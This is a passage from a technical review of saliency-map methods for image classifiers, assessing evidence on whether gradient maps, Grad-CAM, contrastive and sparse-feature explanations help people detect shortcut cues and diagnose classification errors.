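Testers rated the faulty model much lower than the normal one when they used gradient maps or SmoothGrad, but slightly higher when they used integrated gradients, possibly because this last method multiplies by the image, which can leave the dog's outline visible even when the network relies on the scenery. All three methods had scored about equally well in the automatic comparison with the correct maps, so that comparison did not predict which maps would help people.

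Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that people rejected this model less clearly than the others and that some still recommended it. The ratings also show that some fine maps can make people doubt a model whose labels look right. Most testers said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. The backgrounds were large and appeared in every photograph in this condition, so the result does not show whether people would notice a small or occasional cue.

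### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Someone checking a new model usually does not know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The cues they planted were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images from children in the stage before puberty.

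They measured a model's reliance on a cue $c$ tied to class $j$ as

$$P\big(f(x\oplus c)=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $x\oplus c$ is the image with the cue added. If adding the tag to 100 X-rays that the model had placed in other classes moves 90 of them into the tagged class, the score is 0.9. A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and cue.

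The SSIM scores below are for the hand X-rays. The ideal map marks only the cue. Guided Backprop often produces clean outlines even from scrambled networks.

| Comparison | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: faulty model and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: normal model and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: faulty and normal models on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
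| Blur: faulty model and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it to some extent when the model did not. For the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map was closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the faulty model's (0.71). A tag has sharp edges, and gradient maps often highlight edges whatever the network has learned. A tester who sees the tag highlighted may therefore reject a sound model. Guided Backprop scored highest at marking the tag, but it also produced the most pronounced false alarms.

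The third row covers the case where the tester has only images without the tag. A low score means that the two models' maps differ, but the tester has only one of the models and does not know what the other's maps would look like. Two normal networks with different starting weights might also produce different maps, and Adebayo and colleagues report no score for such a pair. Their conclusion that the maps do not expose an unknown cue is reasonable, but it depends more on the tester having only one model and no tagged images than on this score.

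They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog-breed models from 1 to 5. They warned one group of participants that the model might rely on a misleading cue and did not warn the other. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested a ranking of the most influential training images and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

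| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Faulty model, no hint | Normal model, with hint | Faulty model, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without the hint, SmoothGrad lowered the typical rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt rather than rejection. The hint did not change the typical rating of either model among people who saw SmoothGrad maps. Only people who had both the hint and TCAV rejected the faulty model. However, TCAV needs examples of the cue, so it can only test for a cue that someone already suspects.

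The two studies by Adebayo and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a fine map alone will expose an unknown shortcut. Neither study included Grad-CAM, so they do not show that a coarse map would do better.

### Tags, backgrounds and blur

The type of cue affects what each kind of map could show. A fine map could trace the letters of a hospital tag, showing the tester both what the cue is and where it is. A coarse map would mark the corner of the X-ray, and the tester could probably find the tag there by looking. But if the tag lay close to a bone, the marked patch might cover both. For a snowy or bamboo background, a coarse map has the advantage of marking one obvious region.

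Localised and sparse maps both have difficulty revealing that a classifier relies on background blur. A blurred background has few edges for a gradient map to mark. Grad-CAM might mark the blurred area, but the tester would probably conclude that the classifier relies on the objects in the background. A method that masks patches by blurring them could miss the cue entirely, because blurring an already blurred patch changes almost nothing. To find the cue, the tester would have to suspect blur first, then change the sharpness of the whole background and watch the output.

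### A marker that is not there

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) compares a coarse method with a fine one in a small demonstration. Birchfield trained one network to separate cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10 pictures, with 300 training images per class. He trained a second network on the same pictures after adding a white square, 5 pixels wide, to the top left corner of every automobile. The second network was right on 98 per cent of marked test images but only 63 per cent of clean ones. The first was right on 83.5 per cent of marked images and 86.5 per cent of clean ones.

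He recorded how often a map's highest point fell inside the marker's square. The square covers 25 of 1,024 pixels, so a random point would land there 2.4 per cent of the time.

| Network and test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network, marked images | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut network, marked images | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut network, clean images | 56% | 92% |

On marked images, both methods located the cue almost every time, and neither peaked at the marker when the network did not use it. Resolution made little difference, partly because the marker was not small compared with the cells of this Grad-CAM map. The network appears to shrink the image only once before its last convolutional layer, which would make each cell 2 pixels wide. A marker of the same proportions in a 224 by 224 photograph would be 35 pixels wide, slightly wider than a ResNet50 cell. The demonstration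 therefore does not test a marker much smaller than a cell.

The results on clean images are more puzzling, because there was no marker for the maps to highlight. Birchfield takes Grad-CAM's 92 per cent to mean that it is the more trustworthy detector when the cue is not in the image. This makes sense if the aim is to find a fault of the whole model, because a tester who has never seen the marker would notice that map after map peaks in an empty corner and would have a reason to investigate.

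The same peak in the corner may or may not explain the network's output for a single clean image. If the network outputs "cat" because the corner has no white square, the peak is correct, and adding a square there would probably change the output. But if the network outputs "automobile" because of the wheels, the peak gives the wrong reason. The percentages do not distinguish these cases. One could cover the corner with a neutral patch and see whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the peak reveals something about the model but does not explain its output for that image.

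The edge of the picture may explain such peaks. Convolutional networks commonly pad the image with zeros, so a filter that has learned to detect a white square in the top left corner may also respond weakly to the corner itself. Grad-CAM would then mark the corner even in images without a square.

These figures deserve some caution because the chapter covers only one small network and does not give the number of test images. Birchfield also says that an AI model wrote the book from AI-written course notes.

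### Pooling maps across images

A misleading cue is easy to spot when 50 maps highlight the same corner, but harder when it moves around or appears in few images. Averaging the maps can hide such a cue. Suppose a watermark appears in 20 of 100 images, spread evenly over the four corners. Each corner then contains it in only 5 images, so averaging the maps pixel by pixel leaves each corner with a twentieth of the weight that the watermark has in a single map. Grouping the maps by the position of their bright areas would probably produce four small groups instead of one group for the watermark.

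Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, pool maps by the name of the marked object instead of its position. A separate program divides each image into named segments, such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark". For a segment that covers the set of pixels $M_i$ in a map $A$, they compute the average score

$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{u\in M_i}A(u),$$

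ignore its sign, and collect the results in a segment attribution table. They then combine the tables of many images.

How a method averages segment scores across images determines whether a rare cue stands out. It can average a segment's scores over only the images that contain the segment, or over all images, counting those without it as zeros. Hinns and Martens tested a network on horses and zebras after adding watermarks to random corners of the zebra pictures. When they averaged over only the images that contain each segment, the watermark scored 0.0135, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013. If the watermark appeared in a fifth of the images and the mane in all of them, counting zeros would reduce the watermark's score to 0.0027, below the mane's.

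They also trained networks with different amounts of watermarked data, which makes it possible to test for a trend. A faithful method should give the watermark more weight as networks rely on it more. If a method marks the watermark equally strongly for every network, its maps reflect the picture rather than the network's reliance on the watermark. This test is stricter than comparing one faulty network with one normal network, because the maps must track how strongly each network relies on the watermark, not only whether it does.

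A second experiment used photographs of actions that mostly took place in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock walls. Hinns and Martens compared a network trained on these photographs with one also trained on photographs with other surroundings. They made a table for each of three actions in each network, and the person was the most influential segment in only one of the six. The tables showed that the second, less biased network relied more on the person and generally less on surroundings such as rock and water, although it still depended heavily on backgrounds.

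Averaging within segments also changes the comparison between fine and coarse maps. In the invented snow example, the slope at each pixel swings between −1 and 3, but its average over the whole snowfield is close to 1. A segment table would show the snow as one influential item, even though the gradient map looks like specks. Grad-CAM, by contrast, gives nearly the same score to two small segments in the same cell, so the table cannot show which of them mattered.

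The average also favours small segments. If a snowfield of 25,000 pixels has an average score of 0.002 and a stamp of 100 pixels has an average of 0.01, the stamp ranks first, although the snow's total is 50 times as large. The tables can also only list segments that the segmentation program finds. In some experiments, Hinns and Martens gave the program twelve names per class, which ChatGPT had suggested and they had edited. A watermark that nobody names could remain part of "background", so some unknown cues may still be hard to find.

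### Groups of images with the same shortcut

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) need to know which attribute might be misleading, but they do not need names for segments. In one of their datasets, of land birds and water birds, 98 per cent of the training images of each type have the matching background. They compare the model under test with a reference model, which learns to recognise the birds from balanced data, and an attribute model, which learns to recognise the background.

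They divide each image into a grid and rank the cells by their average map score. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the rankings for the tested, attribute and reference models. After removing from $u$ and $v$ what a straight-line fit can predict from $w$, they correlate the remainders:

$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}(r_{u|w},r_{v|w})=\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{R}z_{1,i}\,z_{2,i},$$

where $R$ is the number of cells and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the standardised remainders. If the tested model emphasises the water behind a bird more than the reference model would suggest, and the attribute model does too, the product for those cells is positive. The positive products form a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the reference and attribute models gives a map of the evidence for the bird itself.

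The product can also be positive when both models give a cell less weight than expected, so Achara and colleagues warn against reading the map as a direct measure of importance.

They then sort the images into groups with similar pairs of maps, usually eight groups per dataset. In a set of portraits where the task was to recognise blond hair, nine of one group's ten most typical images showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. The model misclassified nine of the ten. Blond men were rare in its training data. An average over the whole dataset could have hidden this pattern.

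To see whether the groups help locate errors in new images, they formed the groups and measured their error rates on half of the test images. Each image in the other half received the risk score

$$s(x)=\sum_k \pi_k(x)\,\epsilon_k,$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the error rate of group $k$ and $\pi_k(x)$ is the degree to which the image belongs to it. An image that belongs 75 per cent to a group with an error rate of 0.4 and 25 per cent to one with a rate of 0.1 has a score of 0.325. Checking the 20 per cent of images with the highest scores uncovered substantially more than 20 per cent of the errors in all five datasets.

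Chapagai and colleagues found that the location of a map's weight barely helps to detect errors in chest X-rays, which seems to conflict with this result. But the risk score uses much more information, including two extra models, a known attribute and a sample of labelled errors. It also directs a person to a risky set of images and does not prove that the shortcut caused each error in it.

Masking gives some evidence that the maps separate the bird from its surroundings. With a ResNet50, hiding the one-eighth of the image with the most evidence for the bird lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points. Hiding random cells lowered it by 8.7 points, and hiding the cells with the most shortcut evidence raised it by 1.3. But in tissue images from different hospitals, hiding the shortcut cells lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and widened the gap between the best and worst subgroups. Achara and colleagues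 suggest that a hospital's staining or scanner affects the whole image, which leaves no separate region to remove.

The risk ranking beat random inspection across different grid resolutions. The default grid had 56 by 56 cells, each 4 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image, while the masking test used 16 by 16 cells, each 14 pixels wide. The finer grid could separate a leaf vein from the tissue beside it, but only if the underlying map has that much detail. A ResNet50 Grad-CAM map still has only 49 independent cells after interpolation to a 56 by 56 grid.

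## Can one explanation show both the object and the detail?

A Grad-CAM map can separate a dog from the cat beside it, but not one stripe from the next. Guided Grad-CAM, which *Grad-CAM* introduced together with the coarse method, tries to add the missing detail. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by a Guided Backprop map:

$$C_i=\tilde L_c(i)\,B_i,$$

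where $\tilde L_c(i)$ is the enlarged Grad-CAM value at pixel $i$ for class $c$ and $B_i$ is the Guided Backprop value. A pixel stands out only if both values are high. Suppose two neighbouring pixels on a tiger cat have Grad-CAM values of 0.80 and 0.79 and Guided Backprop values of 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.72 and 0.08. The coarse map hardly changes from one pixel to the next, so nearly all the visible detail comes from Guided Backprop.

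*Grad-CAM* made a separate map for each of two kinds of object in a photograph, then asked 43 online workers which kind a map showed. They were right 61.2 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4 per cent with Guided Backprop alone, while guessing would be right half the time. The coarse factor therefore added information about the class that the fine map lacked. But the workers were not shown plain Grad-CAM maps, so the test does not show what the fine factor adds to the coarse one.

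The same paper also compared the maps with the effect of covering patches of the image. The rank correlation was 0.168 for Guided Backprop, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, so multiplying Grad-CAM by Guided Backprop barely changed the correlation. But because the comparison covered whole patches, it could hardly measure any benefit from fine detail.

In a second user test, 54 workers compared maps from a more accurate network and a less accurate one. On a scale from −2 to 2, they favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backprop. Both networks had labelled every photograph correctly, so the test did not show whether the maps help people diagnose errors. The researchers also used Guided Grad-CAM to examine a VGG network's mistakes and found that some strange predictions had sensible causes. They did not test whether other people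 could diagnose mistakes this way.

The most complete diagnosis in the Grad-CAM paper used the plain coarse map. A network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses misclassified female doctors and male nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the face and hair. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The diagnosis did not require a map fine enough to separate the face from the hair.

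### Detail that comes from the photograph

The fine factor may also show edges in the photograph that the classifier did not use. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain how this can happen in a small network with random weights. Let $y$ be a patch of the image, $w_1,\dots,w_N$ the filters and $v_1,\dots,v_N$ the weights that connect their responses to the class score. Up to scale, the Guided Backprop signal at the patch is

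$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,v_i)\;\mathbf 1[w_i\cdot y>0]\;w_i.$$

Only filters that respond to the patch contribute, and on average they resemble it slightly. Guided Backprop discards the negative weights $v_i$, so the resemblances add up while the random differences between filters cancel. With enough filters, the result is approximately the input image, whichever class the user selects. A plain gradient keeps the negative weights, so the resemblances cancel too, leaving only noise.

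The proof does not carry over directly to trained networks, because their weights are not random. But when Nie and colleagues computed maps of a tabby cat for other classes in a trained VGG-16, the Guided Backprop maps hardly changed, while the gradient maps changed greatly.

If Guided Backprop, the fine factor, is nearly a copy of the photograph, Guided Grad-CAM just shows the picture's edges inside the Grad-CAM patch. It would show a tiger cat's stripes even if the classifier had relied on the ears, as long as the patch covered both. Guided Backprop marked the relevant object in the two-object pictures of *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, but Grad-CAM already provides that information. A plain gradient map would be a safer fine factor because it changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network, although it would probably bring back the specks.

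### Why this class and not that one?

A contrastive map adds detail by changing the question from "Why P?" to "Why P, rather than Q?", as *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) puts it. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), layer-wise relevance propagation was applied to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. It gave the same map for "zebra" as for "African elephant", with both animals marked. The contrastive map for "zebra" marked only the zebra.

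When a classifier has to distinguish two similar dog breeds, the evidence for both classes lies on the same animal. Suppose it labels an Alaskan malamute "husky", and each class score is the sum of the evidence from three parts of the dog. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the dog | Evidence for "husky" | Evidence for "malamute" | Husky minus 0.6 × malamute | Husky minus malamute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
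| Face | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Body | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Tail | 1 | 3 | −0.8 | −2 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 3.8 | 1 |

The ordinary maps for "husky" and "malamute" both cover the whole dog. The body contributes 3 to each score, so it cannot explain why the classifier wrongly chose "husky". Subtracting the "malamute" map from the "husky" map removes the body and leaves the face, which favoured "husky", and the tail, which favoured "malamute". If the method then applies ReLU, it also removes the tail, whose value is negative, and only a second map with the classes reversed would show it.

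Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, apply this subtraction to the weights that Grad-CAM gives to the feature maps:

$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d,$$

where $c$ is the class to explain, $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. With $\gamma=0$ the result is ordinary Grad-CAM. By default the method uses $\gamma=0.6$ and averages comparisons with the three most similar classes. In one example, Grad-CAM marks the body of a blue grosbeak, a bird that shares its blue body with another species, the grandala. The contrastive map marks the wings, where the two differ in colour. The method needs no picture of a grandala, because the classifier's weights for that class are enough.

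A contrastive Grad-CAM map marks a smaller area than a standard Grad-CAM map, but its resolution is the same. If the classifier has a 7 by 7 grid, the map can isolate a face that fills a few cells, but not the colour of the eyes.

The main evidence for *Finer-CAM* comes from automatic tests. *Finer-CAM* measured how much more the classifier's confidence in the target class fell than its confidence in the most similar class when the most strongly marked 5 per cent of pixels were masked. For one set of bird photographs, the difference was 0.192 with the contrastive map and 0.174 with Grad-CAM. The ordinary deletion score hardly changed, from 0.079 to 0.076. One would expect these results from a method that changes which classes a map distinguishes between, but the gain is modest.

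A user can also get a contrastive map without choosing the rival class. The derivative of the probability $p_t$ of class $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i}=p_t(1-p_t)\left[\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_i}\right],\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{z_k}}.$$

The expression in brackets subtracts the gradients of the other classes, giving more weight to classes with higher scores. Explaining the probability instead of the class score therefore compares the predicted class mainly with the other high-scoring classes. Wang and Wang proposed this method in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated their experiments.

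The replication used bird photographs for which a VGG-16's second choice had a probability above 0.1. On average, the second choice held a 0.29 share of the top two classes' combined probability. Eriksson and colleagues then blurred everything except the areas marked as evidence for the second choice. Its share rose to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM maps and to 0.76 with contrastive ones, although both left the same number of pixels unblurred. These numbers closely matched the original results, but the replication's maps had much larger negative areas. Eriksson and colleagues attribute this to undocumented choices in how the original paper displayed its maps. Such choices don't change the masking scores, but they would affect a person reading the maps.

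For one bird, the contrastive map put much of the evidence for the top class on a few spots of background, which Eriksson and colleagues read as a possible shortcut. But subtraction can hide a shortcut too. If snow raises the scores for "husky" and "malamute" equally, it vanishes from a map that compares the two, even if both classes scored high only because of the snow. The snow would still appear in a map that compares "husky" with "pug".

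These masking tests do not involve people, and they measure the two-class comparison that contrastive maps are designed for. In the user study by Samuel and colleagues, people identified the true class's map less often with contrastive excitation backprop than with Grad-CAM, so a narrower map was not easier to recognise.

### What "granularity" means in the 2025 taxonomy

Elisha and colleagues organise such questions by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is either pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not malamute?"). Granularity is how broad the class in the question is, not how large the marked area is. A map for the coarse-grained question "Why dog?" might mark only a nose, while a map for the fine-grained question "Why husky?" might mark an entire snowfield.

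With many saliency methods, the user can answer all of these questions by changing the quantity the method explains. Here $z_A$ is the score of class $A$, and $G$ and $H$ are groups of classes.

| Question | Quantity to explain |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | $z_A$ |
| Why husky and not malamute? | $z_A-z_B$ |
| Why dog? | $\sum_{c\in G}z_c$ |
| Why dog and not cat? | $\sum_{c\in G}z_c-\sum_{c\in H}z_c$ |

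To answer "Why husky and not other dogs?", Elisha and colleagues subtract the sum of the other breeds' scores from the husky's score. With ten other breeds, evidence that adds 3 to every breed's score changes the result by 3 − 30 = −27 instead of cancelling out. Subtracting the average of the other breeds' scores would avoid this.

One study compared ten methods on four classifiers by blacking out the marked pixels and measuring how the relevant probabilities changed. Iterated integrated attributions, which combines gradients from several layers of the network, performed best. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 25.1 on questions about two similar classes, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for integrated gradients. It also came first on questions about groups.

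The test results do not establish that coarse maps explain even fine distinctions better than pixel-level ones, because the smallest mask covered 10 per cent of the image, or about 5,000 pixels at 224 by 224. If a map correctly marked a leaf vein of 900 pixels, even the smallest mask would include about 4,100 other pixels. The taxonomy helps to state what a person wants to know, but because all the tests were automatic, they did not show that answering the right question helps that person find an error.

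### Swapping features until the answer is right

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) presents a method designed to show which parts of the object in a misclassified image led to the wrong label and which would have to change to produce the right one. The method needs the true label and a set of correctly classified images (20 in the paper's experiments), so it can explain known errors but not detect new ones.

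It starts by scoring each position in the network's last convolutional layer, a step called saliency partition. For position $k$, with coordinates $(x_k,y_k)$, it weakens the features $h$ around that position and records the loss of confidence:

$$s_k=p(h)-p\big(h\odot(1-G_k)\big),\qquad G_k(i,j)=\exp\left(-\frac{(i-x_k)^2+(j-y_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the network's prediction and $\odot$ multiplies the grids position by position. With $\sigma=0.8$, the value they used, the feature at the centre disappears, its four nearest neighbours lose 46 per cent of their strength and the diagonal neighbours lose 21 per cent. On a 7 by 7 grid this affects an area roughly three cells wide, which is fine enough to distinguish a bird's head from its feet but not to isolate a feather.

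$s_k$, which Zhang, Yin and Lee call an approximate Shapley value, measures only the effect of removing a feature from the complete set. If the head and the wing are each enough to produce the wrong label, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero, whereas Shapley values would divide the credit between them.

The method then takes the position with the highest score and replaces its feature with one from the correctly classified images. It considers only features that were important in those images, and picks the one that maximises

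$$\rho(h_{\text{old}},h_{\text{new}})+\log p_a,$$

where $\rho$ measures the similarity of the two features and $p_a$ is the probability of the correct class $a$ after the swap. The first term favours replacing a head with a similar head, and the second favours a replacement that corrects the prediction. The method repeats the scoring and swapping until the network gives the right label, or gives up after 100 rounds.

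Finally, it compares the features before and after. One map marks where the original features were stronger, weighted by their original scores, and shows what supported the wrong label. The other marks where the new features are stronger and shows what supported the correction. For a cactus wren that the network had labelled "geococcyx" (a roadrunner), the first map marked the head and the second marked the feet. The feature that corrected the label came from another photograph, so the second map shows where a change would have helped, not necessarily evidence that the network overlooked in this bird.

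Zhang, Yin and Lee tested the maps on birds and dog breeds. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50, including those of SCOUT, which also compares classes, and FG-CAM, which adds detail to class activation maps.

| Method | Birds: insertion (higher is better) | Birds: deletion (lower is better) | Dogs: insertion | Dogs: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature swapping | 43.0 | 10.3 | 42.2 | 12.1 |
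| FG-CAM | 41.3 | 14.6 | 39.6 | 13.1 |
| SCOUT | 33.8 | 13.0 | 32.2 | 11.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 36.4 | 18.6 | 35.1 | 16.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 13.6 | 33.7 | 12.7 |

The new method came first in five of eight comparisons across both datasets and a second network. It is less clear how much the saliency partition contributed. The deletion score for birds was 10.14 without the partition, but the paper's tables disagree on the score with it, with one giving 10.27, which is slightly worse, and another 9.27, which is somewhat better.

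The paper also introduces a compactness score, which divides a map's share of the class evidence by the fraction of positions it marks. Halving the marked area doubles the score if the evidence stays the same, so small maps have a built-in advantage. In another check, of 50 explanations, the partition reduced the number of marked pixels and marked body parts, but this check left out explanations that marked no labelled body part, where the network may have relied on the background.

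The paper describes its maps as clear to human users, but its tests were automatic. Nobody measured whether a person who saw "head" and "feet" understood the mistake better than one who saw a Grad-CAM patch over the bird.

### Sparse features instead of sparse pixels

An explanation can also be sparse in the features it uses. In a ResNet-50, the linear head, or decision layer, computes each class score from 2,048 features. Let $a_k$ be the value of feature $k$ and $w_{kc}$ its weight for class $c$. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the features but replace the decision layer with one in which most weights are zero. They fit it by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty called the elastic net:

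$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{k,c} w_{kc}^2+\alpha\sum_{k,c}|w_{kc}|\right].$$

The absolute values push weak weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more of them. On ImageNet, the sparse layer reached 72.2 per cent accuracy with 20 to 30 features per class, compared with 74.0 for the original layer. When only the ten largest weights per class were kept, accuracy was 69.8 per cent for the sparse layer and 58.5 for the original. Someone who inspects a few leading features therefore sees much more of what determines the output with the sparse layer than with the original.

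Wong and colleagues tested whether people could use these features. They showed online workers five features and their weights for an unnamed class, and asked which of three photographs fitted the class best. The workers chose the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class 63.0 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent with the original layer. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

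The features can also reveal shortcuts. Workers looked at photographs that strongly activated a feature, described what the photographs shared and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They linked "ballplayer" to chain-link fences and "snorkel" to water. When Wong and colleagues edited these patterns into other photographs, the model's predictions changed to "ballplayer" and "snorkel".

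For single errors, the linear layer allows an exact calculation. Setting feature $k$ to zero moves the true class $t$ ahead of the predicted class $p$ if

$$(w_{kp}-w_{kt})\,a_k>z_p-z_t.$$

For example, suppose a model gives a photo of a husky a score of 5 for "wolf" and 4 for "husky", and a snow feature contributes 2 to "wolf" and nothing to "husky". Without that feature, "wolf" scores 3 and the model correctly predicts "husky". Wong and colleagues corrected over 30 per cent of the sparse model's ImageNet errors by setting a single feature to zero. Such a correction is easier when the two scores are close, so it does not prove that the feature was a shortcut. The same snow feature might also be the reason the model correctly identifies an Arctic fox.

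Wong and colleagues then asked workers whether they could see the problematic features in the misclassified photographs. The workers saw synthetic pictures representing the leading feature of the predicted class and the leading feature of the true class, but they did not see either class's label. A control test replaced the problematic feature with a random one.

| Feature shown | Workers saw it in the photograph | Workers thought it the better match |
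|---|---|---|
| Leading feature of the predicted class | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| Random feature | 16.6% | 10.6% |

In most of these cases, the feature responded to something that people could also see. If the tested images were typical, such visible features account for roughly a fifth of all the model's errors (70 per cent of 30 per cent). This test comes closer to error diagnosis than those of the other methods in this section. However, the workers did not have to explain an error, or even know that there was one. In addition, the results apply to the model with the sparse layer, which may make different mistakes from the original.

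A picture of what activates a feature gives some of the detail that an ordinary saliency map leaves out, but it doesn't show where the feature appears in the image being classified. The network also contains the location. In a ResNet-50, each $a_k$ is the average of one feature map, so a class activation map is a weighted sum of 2,048 feature maps, or of 20 to 30 with a sparse layer. A program could show these few maps separately, each beside a picture of what activates it. For the husky on snow, one map might mark the ground next to a picture of snow texture, and another might mark the head next to a picture of pointed ears. Each marked area would be as coarse as Grad-CAM's, so the detail would have to come from the picture beside it. Wong and colleagues did not give workers a location in the misclassification test, so it remains untested whether the combination would help people find the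 cause of an error.
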